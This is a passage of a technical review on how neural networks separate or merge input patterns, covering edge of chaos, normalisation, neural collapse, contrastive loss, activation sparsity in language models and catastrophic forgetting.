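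Joudaki and Hofmann prove that each nonlinear function has exactly one cosine towards which all pairs of distinct inputs move. It is 1 for the ReLU, 0 for tanh (an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1) and 0.76 for the GELU, a smoothed relative of the ReLU. It is also 1 for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and pairs approach it quickly. Near 1, each layer shrinks the remaining difference to 15% of its size (a slope of 0.15), so after about 46 layers a computer using 32-bit numbers could not tell any two inputs apart. Joudaki and Hofmann list the ReLU as converging exponentially too, from a slope of 0.95, but its exact slope is 1, so it converges much more slowly. *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (2019) supports the slower rate with a proof that convergence is slower than exponential for networks on the boundary where this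 slope equals 1.

The size of the weights matters for tanh, because it determines how much of the curve the units use. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, followed pairs of inputs through random tanh networks with 1,000 units per layer. Each layer multiplies a small squared distance between two patterns by

χ₁ = σ_w² × average of (slope of tanh)²

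where σ_w² sets the variance of the weights. Large weights push many units onto the flat ends of the curve, where differences vanish, but they magnify differences in the remaining units by even more. If χ₁ is 1.5, a small squared distance grows about 58-fold in ten layers. If χ₁ is below 1, nearby patterns converge.

Poole and colleagues call a network ordered if it makes similar inputs converge and chaotic if it separates them. For a fixed spread of biases, weak weights make all inputs converge, because the biases add the same constants for every input. With stronger weights, the cosine between two inputs' activity patterns settles between 0 and 1, and very strong weights make the patterns orthogonal. In their networks, the cosine took about 20 layers to settle, while the patterns' lengths took about four.

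Neither regime suits a very deep network. In the ordered regime, the last layers cannot distinguish the inputs. In the chaotic regime, two nearly identical images end up as different as two unrelated ones, which is a more extreme version of the noise problem in random expansion. Practitioners therefore often choose starting weights that put χ₁ near 1, the "edge of chaos", where small distances are roughly preserved. Larger distances still shrink there, so it gradually becomes hard to tell which pairs of inputs were more similar to begin with.

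Real layers have a limited number of units, which shifts the edge of chaos. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) illustrates why with a network in which each layer multiplies the squared distance between two inputs by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average over many networks stays constant, but the distance shrinks in most of them, since 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99. A few networks that happen to draw 1.1 more often keep the average up. Because a practitioner trains only one network, its weights need a slightly larger variance than the theory for infinite width suggests. In simulated tanh networks of width 64, with a bias variance of 0.05, the weight variance had to be 0.14 larger. The signals that adjust the weights during training follow the same pattern. Over 96 layers, the typical squared signal fell to 8% of its starting size with the uncorrected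 variance and to 83% with the corrected one.

### How normalisation restores orthogonality

Layer normalisation subtracts a pattern's mean across units and divides by its standard deviation. Placed after the ReLU, it removes the shared average, so the new map is

(κ(ρ) − κ(0)) / (1 − κ(0))

This is the conversion from cosine to correlation used above, and it acts like inhibition that cancels average excitation. A cosine of 0.8 now falls to 0.75 after one layer, 0.47 after five, 0.17 after ten and 0.01 after twenty. The position of the normalisation matters. Joudaki and Hofmann show that layer normalisation before the ReLU does not change the map in a very wide random network, because the incoming totals already average zero. RMS normalisation, which rescales a pattern without subtracting its mean, leaves the map unchanged in either position.

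Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, only slow the change in angle. In Joudaki and Hofmann's model, the new cosine is a weighted average of the input cosine ρ and κ(ρ), the cosine the layer would produce without the bypass. If the bypass has 90% of the weight, one ReLU layer raises the cosine of orthogonal inputs to 0.03 instead of 0.32.

Batch normalisation works across inputs instead of across units, rescaling each unit according to its activity over a batch of inputs processed together. In *Batch Normalization Orthogonalizes Representations in Deep Random Networks*, Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach (2021) analysed random networks with no activation function, using a version that divides by the unit's root-mean-square activity without subtracting the mean.

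A batch of two inputs shows how this separates them. If the inputs are similar, most units respond to both with totals that differ little compared with their size. In a few units, both totals happen to be close to zero and the difference is relatively large. Dividing each unit by its own activity enlarges those units' share of the pattern, and with it the share of the difference. In a wide layer the cosine changes from ρ to

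(1 − √(1 − ρ²)) / ρ

so 0.8 becomes 0.5, then 0.27, then 0.14.

For larger batches, Daneshmand and colleagues prove that the average departure from orthogonality shrinks exponentially with depth, down to a floor proportional to the batch size divided by the square root of the layer's width. Their proof assumes that the patterns in a batch stay linearly independent at every layer. In experiments, the dependence on width closely matched the prediction.

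They also tested whether starting with orthogonal patterns helps training. Deeper networks trained more slowly, and the slowdown was greater the further the initial patterns were from orthogonal. When they chose starting weights that made the patterns orthogonal in ReLU networks without batch normalisation, the slowdown with depth disappeared. This suggests that a network starting with aligned patterns spends many training steps separating them before it can begin to classify.

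### How training moves patterns

Suppose the last layer of a classifier has a weight vector w for each class. It takes the dot product of each w with the activity pattern h and converts the results into probabilities. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The change in h that reduces this loss fastest is in the direction

w(correct class) − average of all w, weighted by the classes' probabilities

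Two classes, A and B, have weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two inputs have patterns (1.1, 1) and (1, 1.1), whose cosine is 0.995. If the first input belongs to A and the second to B, a step of size 1 moves them in opposite directions, to about (1.58, 0.53) and (0.53, 1.58), and their cosine drops to 0.6. If both belong to A, they move in the same direction, but the second moves further because the network assigned it a lower probability of A. They end at (1.58, 0.53) and (1.53, 0.58), half as far apart as before.

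A real network cannot move each pattern freely, because all inputs share the same weights. The loss is also unaffected by differences that the readout ignores, such as a difference along (1, 1) in this example. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, tends to shrink these differences by gradually removing connections the task does not need.

Training therefore adds dimensions to distinguish objects and removes dimensions to treat different examples of one object alike. *Revealing structure in trained neural networks through dimensionality-based methods* (Farrell, 2020) describes this balance, and experiments with an image classifier suggested that it is general.

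The two processes can dominate at different depths. In *Prune and distill* (2022), Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues compared VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier, with recordings from four visual areas of anaesthetised rats that saw 38 views of each of 10 objects. The intrinsic dimension of activity is roughly the number of coordinates needed to locate a pattern among its neighbours. Earlier work had found that it rises in the first layers of such networks and falls in later ones. In the rats, it rose from V1 to the third area in the hierarchy and fell in the fourth.

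In VGG-16, units in the early layers of the trained network carried more information about contrast than units in an untrained copy, while those in late layers carried less. Information about edge orientation also rose and then fell, peaking at a later layer. The trained network thus builds up simple visual features and then discards them in deeper layers, and object identity emerges sharply only in late layers. The rat recordings could not show the initial rise in contrast information because they began at V1, after the earlier stages of vision. They also covered only four areas, so the evidence for the rise and fall in dimension is limited.

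### Neural collapse

If training continues after a classifier gets every training example right, the patterns in its last layer before the readout take on a simple geometry. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks, using three architectures and seven sets of images, and found four changes:

1. The patterns for different examples of a class converge on the class mean, so variation within a class shrinks towards zero.
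2. After the overall mean is subtracted, the class means become equally long and equally far apart in angle.
3. The readout's weight vector for each class comes to point in the same direction as that class's mean.
4. The readout therefore picks the class whose mean is nearest to the pattern.

Geometry fixes the angle in the second change. Take K vectors of length 1 with the same cosine c between every pair. The squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. No squared length can be negative, so c cannot be lower than −1/(K − 1). Class means centred on their overall mean add up to zero, which puts them exactly at this limit:

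cos(angle between two class means) = −1 / (K − 1)

When K class means are the same distance from their average and separated by equal angles around it, the cosine between any two directions from that average is −1/(K − 1). Two classes therefore point in opposite directions, three are 120° apart, ten are about 96° apart (cosine −0.11), and a thousand are almost orthogonal (cosine −0.001). Orthogonal class means of equal length also satisfy this rule, because subtracting their average gives them these cosines. The arrangement needs at least K − 1 dimensions.

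The V1 responses that Corbo and colleagues recorded in trained mice moved towards this geometry but did not shrink to points. Neural collapse describes the limit of long training on a fixed set of examples.

Papyan and colleagues found that networks became more accurate on new images and more robust to adversarial changes as their training patterns collapsed. The link between collapse and accuracy is weaker than this suggests. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) showed that patterns for test images do not collapse in the same way. In several settings, networks whose training patterns had collapsed further did worse on new images or when researchers reused their patterns for another task. The worse results on other tasks are unsurprising, because if all pictures of dogs produce the same pattern, a later readout cannot distinguish breeds.

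### Separation builds up layer by layer

Neural collapse concerns the last layer, but classes begin to tighten and separate in earlier layers. Researchers measure this with a ratio D, the variation within classes divided by the variation between them, which falls as classes become tighter and better separated. In 2023 Hangfeng He and Weijie Su reported that each layer of a trained classifier tends to reduce a ratio of this kind by about the same factor, so a plot of log D against depth is roughly a straight line. If each layer halves D, ten layers reduce it roughly a thousandfold.

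*The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) partly explains this by proving that D falls at least geometrically across the layers of trained deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. In the same study, D also fell roughly geometrically across the layers of trained ReLU networks. A linear layer can shrink the directions in which examples of a class differ and stretch those that distinguish classes, and each layer can contribute part of that change. The proof therefore accounts for the gradual tightening of classes. It doesn't explain how nonlinear layers separate classes that no flat boundary could separate at the input, because linear layers cannot do this.

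Depth has opposite effects in random and trained ReLU networks. After twenty random layers, a related pair of inputs and an unrelated pair have almost the same cosine similarity, while trained layers increase the contrast between pairs from the same class and pairs from different classes.

### Repelling dissimilar inputs directly

A network does not need class labels to learn to separate inputs. In contrastive learning, each input has a match, often a second altered copy of the same image, and the network learns to give matching inputs similar patterns and all others different ones. A widely used loss for one input is

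loss = −s₊/τ + log Σ exp(s/τ)

Here s₊ is the cosine between the input's pattern and that of its match. The sum runs over the cosines s with the match and all the other inputs in the comparison. The temperature τ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest inputs. The first term pulls the match closer, and the second pushes the others away.

Suppose τ is 0.1, the match has a cosine of 0.9, and two other inputs have cosines of 0.8 and 0.2. The repulsion from each input is proportional to its share of the sum, which is 27% for the input at 0.8 and 0.07% for the one at 0.2, so the nearer input is repelled about 400 times as strongly. Much like pattern separation, the loss acts most strongly on the pairs that are easiest to confuse.

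In 2020 Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola showed that, when the comparison includes very many inputs, this loss divides into two goals. The first, alignment, is for matching inputs to have the same pattern. The second, uniformity, is for the patterns to spread evenly over a sphere. Evenly spread patterns have an average cosine of zero, and in 128 dimensions a typical pair has a cosine about 0.09 above or below zero.

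Neural collapse and contrastive learning merge different inputs. A classifier merges all pictures of dogs because they share a label. A contrastive network pushes pictures of two different dogs apart as if they were unrelated, although a later task may need them together. The choice of matching pairs therefore determines which similarities remain after training.

### Language models

A language model is also a classifier, since it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from a large vocabulary, but it cannot reach full neural collapse. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained small models on simple children's stories with 29,233 different tokens. Equal angles between that many class means would need 29,232 dimensions, and the models had between 64 and 1,024. Perfect prediction was also impossible, because identical contexts in the stories belonged to different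 classes. For example, more than half the stories begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only about three-quarters of those cases.

The 230 models nevertheless moved partway toward neural collapse. Larger models and longer training reduced the variation within each token's class and spread the class means more evenly over a sphere, as the uniformity goal in contrastive learning does. The readout's predictions also matched the nearest class mean more often. But the class means did not line up more closely with the readout's weight vectors as the models grew, so the third step of collapse was largely missing.

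Models closer to collapse predicted unseen text better. Size could explain part of this correlation, since larger models tend to be both closer to collapse and better at prediction. Wu and Papyan therefore also trained models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. The correlation persisted, so size is unlikely to explain all of it, but this does not show that collapse causes better predictions.

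Training also reduces the angle between patterns for things that share properties. In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) studied a simplified transformer that learns facts as triples, such as an animal, the relation "has feature" and the answer "feathers". If two animals have the same answer, their patterns become nearly parallel. When the network then learns that one of them is a bird, it also answers "bird" for the other.

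Xu and colleagues prove this for their simplified model, and experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters gave qualitatively similar results. The order of training mattered. A network that learned the shared property before the new fact could transfer the fact, but one that learned the new fact too early could fit all its training data without being able to transfer it. Presumably it had attached the fact to one animal's pattern before the two patterns merged.

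Separation inside a language model can rise and fall with depth. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, measured how well activity at each layer of 35 models distinguished the two sides of seven contrasts, including positive and negative sentiment and the presence or absence of negation. Separation often peaked at several depths. Researchers commonly study a concept only at the layer where it separates best, which would miss the other peaks. The evidence is preliminary, since Henry works alone and withdrew some of the first version's claims in a revision three months later. Henry also found no support for the prediction that the middle of a peak region is the best place to intervene on a concept.

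Even when two groups of patterns are perfectly separable, the model's output may not yet reflect the difference. Suppose inputs that call for "yes" produce the pattern (2, 0) and those that call for "no" produce (−2, 0), while the output weights for the two words are (0, 1) and (0, −1). A new linear readout could separate the groups without error, but the model's output gives both words a score of zero for every input. A later layer could fix this by rotating the patterns 90° counterclockwise, without changing the angles between them.

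Haolin Yang and colleagues reported in 2025 that when a language model classifies an input using examples in its prompt, separability appears in early layers and alignment with the output develops in later ones. A measure of overlap would detect the change in separability but not a pure rotation, so it can miss a step that determines the model's answer.

Context can also help a network distinguish stored items without changing the angles between them. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) analyses a memory network that scores each stored pattern by its dot product with a query and converts the scores into probabilities. A separate circuit adds a bonus to the memories that fit the context. For a 99% chance of retrieving the right memory out of 1,000, that memory's score must exceed the nearest competitor's by 11.5/β, where β controls how sharply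 the probabilities favour the highest score. With β at 20, the gap must be about 0.58, so if the query alone provides 0.4, context must supply the other 0.18. In the paper's tests on Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model, examples in the prompt similarly narrowed the set of relevant memories, and the query then picked one out.

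## Where sparse activity in artificial networks comes from

A thresholded layer separates similar inputs more strongly when fewer of its units are active. Inhibition controls how many units are active in the fly, while in an artificial network this depends on the activation function, the training objective, and the course of training.

Sparse activity is different from sparse weights. A network has sparse weights if most of its connections are zero. These weights are the same for every input, but the network's coding level, the fraction of its units that are active, can change from one input to the next. None of the weights (1, −1, 1, −1) are zero, but a unit with these weights is inactive for the input (1, 2, 1, 2) because its weighted sum is −2. Some researchers train transformers with mostly zero weights to make their computations easier to follow, but having few connections doesn't guarantee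 that few units are active.

In a transformer, "sparse" can also describe either the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks or the residual stream. Each layer contains a feed-forward block, which uses a weight matrix to map its input to a wider hidden layer, applies an activation function to each hidden unit, and maps the result back to the original width. Hidden units can be exactly zero, so their coding level is easy to count. The residual stream is the running total to which every block adds its output. Its coordinates are positive or negative and almost never zero, so researchers measure its top-k energy instead.

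The share of energy in the top coordinate depends on the choice of axes. The patterns (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, and a rotation turns one into the other. If the later weights are rotated to match, the network's output does not change, but the share drops from 100% to 25%. The hidden layer's axes can't be rotated freely in this way, because its activation function acts on each unit separately.

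### Rectification and training

In a new network with random weights, about half the units have a negative total input. A ReLU sets their output to zero, so the coding level starts near 50%. Li, You and colleagues (2022) found in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* that training lowers it much further. In T5-Base, a language model with 3,072 units in each hidden layer, it fell to 2.7% on average, ranging from 1.1% to 12% across layers.

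In the first layer, every unit fired for some of about 410,000 tokens, and 93.5% of the units fired for fewer than a tenth of them. The low average therefore did not come from dead units, which never fire.

To test whether sparse activity depends on meaningful data, Li and colleagues trained image classifiers on random data. With random labels, or with random pixels in place of images, fewer than 10% of units in each layer were active. With an endless supply of new random images and labels, which no network could memorise, the share rose to between 10% and 20% in some middle layers. Meaningful data therefore affects the share of active units but is not necessary to keep it low.

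The researchers suspect the training process itself. Suppose a layer's output is the sum of each unit's activity a times its vector of output weights v, and the target is y. At the start of training the output weights are random, with an average of zero, so they have no relation to the target, and

expected squared error = |y|² + Σ a² × (average of |v|²)

Every active unit therefore adds error on average, and gradient descent reduces its activity. A unit that is silent for an input receives no signal from that input to become active again. Li and colleagues prove that the average gradient also lowers activity under cross-entropy loss. Their proof covers only the start of training, before the output weights become related to the targets, so it does not explain the level at which activity settles.

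More recent ReLU models vary widely in how sparse their activity is. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in which an average of 911 of 5,632 hidden units were active. *BitSparse* (2026) measured two models that use a squared ReLU, which squares the positive totals.

| Model | Units active after training | Source |
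|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 2.7% | Li and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16, an image classifier | 6.3% | Li and colleagues |
| Nemotron-H, 8 billion parameters | 7.3% | *BitSparse* |
| Language model, 1.5 billion parameters | 16% | Cetin and colleagues |
| Modded-NanoGPT, 162 million parameters | 18% | *BitSparse* |

These models differ in size, design and training data, so the table does not isolate the effect of any one factor. Within the T5 family, Li and colleagues found that wider layers had a lower percentage of active units but more active units in total.

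Most current language models use smoother activation functions that almost never give exactly zero, so counting nonzero units would put their coding level near 100%. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) instead measured how much activity a model can do without. They kept the largest entries of each pattern until these made up a chosen share of the summed absolute activity, and set the rest to zero. With a share of 80%, for example, (5, 3, 1, 1) becomes (5, 3, 0, 0). They found the largest fraction of zeros at which the model kept 99% of its accuracy. In three families of open-weight models, this fraction tended to grow with model size. It is a looser measure of sparseness than the fraction of silent units, because it also counts active units that the model can do without.

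### Penalties and k-winner rules

Designers can also encourage sparse activity by adding an L1 penalty, the sum of absolute activities, to the training loss. The patterns (5, 0) and (3, 4) have the same length, but the penalty is 5 for the first and 7 for the second, so it favours the pattern concentrated in one unit. The penalty also pushes a unit's activity toward zero equally hard however small the activity gets, which drives weak responses to zero. A penalty on squared activity pushes less as the activity shrinks, so it leaves many units slightly active.

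Cetin and colleagues trained a model with a mild L1 penalty, and it used fewer than 30 of its 5,632 units on average, or about 0.5%. Its mean accuracy on seven tests was 46.2%, compared with 46.4% without the penalty. Performance started to suffer when average activity fell below that 0.5% level. Even under the strongest penalty, a small fraction of tokens still activated several hundred units.

A network can lower the penalty without becoming sparser. Halving a unit's activity and doubling its output weights halves its penalty and leaves the output unchanged, so designers usually limit the size of the weights as well. The penalty can also leave some units "dead", meaning that they no longer respond to any input. If 9,000 of 10,000 units are dead and 500 of the others are active, the coding level is 5%, but the code is dense because half of the working units are active.

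A k-winner rule keeps the k largest activities in a layer and sets the rest to zero, much as inhibition does in the fly's mushroom body. Li and colleagues applied it to an image classifier with k = 128 out of 3,072 units. Accuracy was 74.8% with and without the rule. When 40% of the training labels were wrong, the k-winner network reached 62.1% and the ordinary one 59.4%. However, the designer has to choose k in advance, and the same k applies to simple and complicated inputs.

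### Why noise silences units

In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) produced sparse activity without a sparsity penalty or a k-winner rule. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units to reconstruct images from copies with random noise added.

The noise adds a random amount to each unit's total, and the resulting error in the unit's activity depends on how far the total is from the threshold. Distances and activity here are measured in standard deviations of the noise. If the total without noise is 2 above the threshold, nearly all the noise passes through, and the mean squared error is 0.96. If the total is exactly at the threshold, the error is 0.5, and the activity is also 0.4 too high on average, because the ReLU passes only upward fluctuations. If the total is 2 below the threshold, the error is only 0.006.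 It is therefore best for a unit's total to be far below the threshold for most inputs and far above it for the few that require the unit to be active.

Larger weights cannot create this margin, because they enlarge the noise by the same factor. Instead, a unit needs a negative bias and weights that match a pattern that varies strongly across the images. Units with similar weights also receive similar noise. If two active units have identical errors, the squared error of their sum is four times that of one unit, whereas independent errors would only double it. This extra error pushes the units to specialise in different patterns.

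The results matched this account. More noise led to fewer active units, and at first no units died. The biases and weight sizes converged on common values, so the layer behaved much like a k-winner layer. A single bias shared by all units worked almost as well as separate biases. On raw images, many units learned to detect edges or spots, as cells in the early visual system do. The activity stayed sparse after the researchers removed the noise. Training against noise thus avoids the near-threshold activity that makes random expansion amplify noise.

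In a small transformer, noise in front of each feed-forward block reduced the active share in the three layers from 17%, 18% and 30% to 6%, 2% and 13%, with no significant loss of performance. The method failed in other settings:

- Units with sigmoid or tanh functions did not become sparse, because those curves are flat at both ends and block noise when a unit is fully on as well as when it is off.
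- AlexNet, an older image classifier, lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on new images, and its apparent sparseness came from dead units.
- When the noise entered only at a deeper layer, a network made the preceding activities so large that the noise hardly mattered.

Bricken and colleagues suggest that brain activity may be sparse mainly to handle noise, with energy savings as a side benefit. Their experiments show that noise is enough to produce sparse activity in some artificial networks, but not what causes it in brains. Noise in the inputs is not necessary, since T5 became sparser without it. Training itself adds randomness, because each update uses only a sample of the data. In *Representation learnt by SGD and Adaptive learning rules*, Park (2022) found that small networks trained to classify handwritten digits had sparser activity with larger learning rates and smaller batches,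 both of which make updates more erratic. Those networks had sigmoid units, so the argument about ReLU thresholds does not explain the result.

### Harder tasks and the final state of a language model

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, studied the last hidden state, which is the residual stream at the final layer for the last token of the prompt. The model uses this state to predict the next token. The paper's main measure was the share of energy in the top 5% or 10% of coordinates.

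On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems at five difficulty levels, the last hidden state of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B became more concentrated as the problems got harder. The absolute correlation with difficulty level was above 0.89 for all three measures of concentration used.

A trend across five levels is a poor guide to single problems. Jin and colleagues also sampled 10,000 problems with difficulty scores from 1 to 10. The correlation between difficulty and top-10% energy was 0.13 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so difficulty accounted for about 2% and 7% of the variation in energy between problems. For the 7B model they report p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁷, but with 10,000 problems a correlation a little above 0.2 is enough to produce such values. They describe the effect as noisy for individual examples and consistent only across datasets.

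Three other kinds of difficulty had the same effect: extra wrong answers in multiple-choice questions, a context that contradicted what the model had learned, and background text of up to 64,000 tokens. Extra answers also make a prompt longer, so the first and third are not independent tests. But length cannot explain everything. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top 5% of coordinates held 76% of the energy when a single random word came before a short question, compared with 57% when a related sentence did.

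The effect appeared mainly in the final layers. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation between top-10% energy and difficulty was weak and had the opposite sign (−0.09). With longer contexts, the middle layers barely changed while the last ones diverged. The model computes next-token probabilities from the last state, so that state's concentration may reflect the model's uncertainty about the next token as much as the difficulty of the problem.

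To see how the pattern arises, Jin and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on artificial facts linked by logical rules. In the largest model, top-5% energy rose from 27.5% to about 32% in the first 1,300 steps, while accuracy climbed above 60%. Top-5% energy then fell to 27.8% by step 5,000, with accuracy steady at about 75%. They interpret the rise as a phase in which the model selects a few useful features, and the fall as one in which it spreads familiar material over many coordinates. At step 2,500, top-5% energy was only slightly lower for memorised facts (29.6%) than for the hardest ones (30.1%), and smaller models showed no consistent difference.

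A long list of independent Gaussian values has about 28% of its energy in the top 5%, so the artificial-facts model started and finished at about the level of a random pattern with no preferred coordinates. The model could still have kept what it had learned, because directions that span many coordinates can carry a great deal of information.

Jin and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that weight decay first shrinks the average absolute activity and that persistently difficult examples can later raise it. Average absolute activity is a poor measure of concentration, because halving every coordinate halves the average but leaves top-5% energy unchanged. The training run on artificial facts also used no weight decay. The proof therefore does not explain the rise and fall the researchers measured.

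Concentration can also guide the choice of worked examples for a prompt, by selecting examples whose concentration matches that of the new problem. With examples chosen this way, Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.6% of MATH-500, against 75.2% with the best competing method, a difference of seven problems.

### What outlier dimensions could do

Many transformers have outlier dimensions, a few residual-stream coordinates that are far larger than the rest for almost every input. These could produce much of an apparent change in sparseness. Suppose one coordinate holds half the energy and the others look Gaussian. The top 5% of coordinates then hold about 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.28, or 64%, of the energy. If a harder input shrinks every coordinate except the outlier by 20%, that share rises to about 72%, although the other coordinates are spread as evenly as before.

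The measurements on Qwen2.5-1.5B are compatible with this. Its top-5% energy was between 57% and 76%, far above the 28% expected from a Gaussian. The random word that raised the figure to 76% also lowered the summed absolute activity by 27% compared with the related sentence. A large group of moderately strong coordinates would have a similar effect, so these numbers do not establish that outliers are responsible. Dividing each coordinate by its typical size across many inputs before measuring would help distinguish the two explanations. Jin and colleagues' measures all use the raw coordinates.

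Outlier coordinates also distort measures of overlap. If two otherwise unrelated patterns each have half their squared norm in the same coordinate, with the same sign, their cosine is 0.5. Subtracting the average pattern removes much of this effect.

### Comparison with mouse visual cortex

Failor and colleagues found that training made mouse V1 respond more sparsely to the gratings used in the task. Jin and colleagues associate familiar material with denser patterns, which looks like the opposite result. Firing rates cannot be negative and each neuron has its own threshold, so rotating the axes would make no sense for a population of cells. V1 cells therefore resemble the hidden units of a feed-forward block much more than the coordinates of a residual stream.

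The mouse study recorded responses to the same gratings before and after training, while most of the language-model results compare a finished model's activity on easy and hard inputs. The run on artificial facts did follow the same inputs over time, and its top-5% energy was almost the same at the end as at the start.

Counts of active hidden units give a closer match, and they show the same trend as the mouse data. In Cetin and colleagues' penalised model, the fewest units fired for tokens such as "doi" or "couldn", which usually precede something predictable. The most fired for informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", and at the beginning of a text, where the model has little context. This may not hold for models trained without an L1 penalty, because the penalty rewards a model for keeping activity low where prediction is easy. In ordinary models, Szatkowski and colleagues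 found that easier tasks tended to tolerate more silencing, but there was no clear trend.

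## Interference, generalisation and the cost of separation

Overlap determines how far a lesson about one input spreads to others.

Consider a linear readout with weights w, whose answer to a pattern x is the dot product w·x. If the right answer to pattern x₁ is t₁, the error is e = t₁ − w·x₁. Gradient descent on the squared error adds a multiple of the pattern to the weights:

change in w = η × e × x₁

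where η is the learning rate. The answer to any other pattern x₂ therefore changes by

η × e × (x₁ · x₂)

If the two patterns are orthogonal, the step does nothing to the answer for x₂, whether that answer was right or wrong.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ both have length 1, so that their dot product is their cosine c. The weights start at zero, and the learning rate η is 1, so one step corrects each error. The readout first learns to output 1 for x₁, which makes its output for x₂ equal to c. It then learns the correct output for x₂, t₂, which changes its output for x₁ from 1 to 1 + c(t₂ − c).

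| Cosine | Answer to x₂ after learning x₁ | Answer to x₁ after learning x₂ = 1 | Answer to x₁ after learning x₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.09 | −0.71 |

When x₁ and x₂ have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and the same answer, learning x₁ produces nine-tenths of the change in output needed for x₂. If their answers are opposite, then learning x₂ after x₁ reverses the answer to x₁.

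The readout can still learn both answers if training alternates between the patterns. Each round multiplies the remaining error by c², where c is the cosine between the patterns, so reducing the error to below 1% takes 4 rounds at a cosine of 0.5 and 22 at 0.9. This works only while training continues on both patterns.

### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network first to add 1 to a number, then to add 2. It lost the first set of sums as it learned the second, whereas people usually forget older material gradually. Researchers call this abrupt loss catastrophic forgetting. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, blamed the overlap between patterns of hidden-unit activity. He noted that extra practice gave no protection, because the weights stop changing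 once the error reaches zero.

French's remedy, activation sharpening, slightly raises the activity of the k most active hidden units and lowers the rest. With a sharpening factor of 0.2, an activity of 0.5 becomes 0.6 in one of the top k units and 0.4 in any other. The network then adjusts its input weights to reproduce the sharpened pattern. Because a weight changes in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from, the output weights of nearly inactive units barely change.

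French tested this on a network with eight hidden units, which learned eleven associations and then a twelfth. He then counted the training cycles it needed to relearn one of the original eleven. An ordinary network needed 330 on average, while the network needed 81 when he sharpened one unit, 53 with two, 175 with three and 326 with four. He suggested sharpening the smallest number of units that gives each input its own set of active units. Eight units can form only 8 sets of one but 28 sets of two, so eleven inputs require two sharpened units, the number that worked best. Because the experiment measured relearning, it shows that old associations became easier to recover, but not that the network still remembered them.

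French's overlap score takes the smaller of two patterns' activities at each unit and averages these values across units. The score is 0.3 for (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0, 1, 0.2), although their cosine is 0.99. It therefore falls as patterns become sparser, even if the two patterns still point in the same direction.

He also thought the trade-off with generalisation was inevitable. His 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, traces forgetting to the same features that let networks generalise, but presents the field's challenge as keeping the advantages of those features without the forgetting. In simulations by the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky, however, activation sharpening reduced interference without harming generalisation. A network can do both because a readout needs overlap only between inputs that share an answer.

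### A fast learner beside a slow one

A small learning rate limits the damage from each step. In the worst case in the table, a rate of 0.01 would move the answer to x₁ by only 0.017, but it would also move the answer to x₂ by only 0.019. A single system with overlapping patterns therefore has difficulty both learning quickly and keeping what it has already learned.

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that mammals have two systems for this reason. The hippocampus stores each new experience quickly, and the dentate gyrus is thought to keep the patterns apart. The hippocampus later reinstates recent memories in the neocortex, changing the synapses there slightly each time. Because these reinstatements are mixed with other experiences, the neocortex gets the alternating practice that the readout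 needed and can gradually learn what many experiences have in common.

The evidence came mainly from amnesia. After surgeons removed much of the hippocampal system from the patient known as HM, he could barely form new memories of events and had lost those from the weeks and months before the surgery. His older memories seemed intact. In some severe cases, memory loss reaches back 15 years or more. People with such damage can still gradually learn skills, such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror, and learn the common structure of a set of items.

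A simpler theory, in which a quickly fading copy forms in the hippocampus while a lasting copy forms elsewhere, could explain much of this. It predicts that animals without a hippocampus will never remember old material better than recent material, but three animal studies found that they did. In two of them, rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of an experience performed at chance, while those that lost it later did much better. The memory outside the hippocampus must have strengthened in the meantime. These experiments support transfer between systems, but they do not test whether that transfer requires separated patterns in the hippocampus.

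### Sparse codes and replay in artificial networks

A sparse expanded layer reduces interference. With 5% of units active, it lowers cosines of 0.5 and 0.9 to about 0.24 and 0.64, according to the threshold formula derived earlier. After the readout learns the opposite answer to x₂, its answer to x₁ is 0.70 and −0.05 in the two cases, compared with 0.25 and −0.71 without the layer. The lower cosines also reduce transfer between the two inputs.

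Shen and colleagues tested their fly-inspired algorithm on 20 classes of images of digits and clothing, which it learned two at a time in a single pass. By the end, accuracy on earlier pairs had dropped by an average of 0.07. The drop was 0.24 to 0.42 for three methods designed to prevent forgetting, and nearly 1 for an ordinary network. The algorithm's final accuracy was 0.11 lower than that of a network trained on all the classes in shuffled order.

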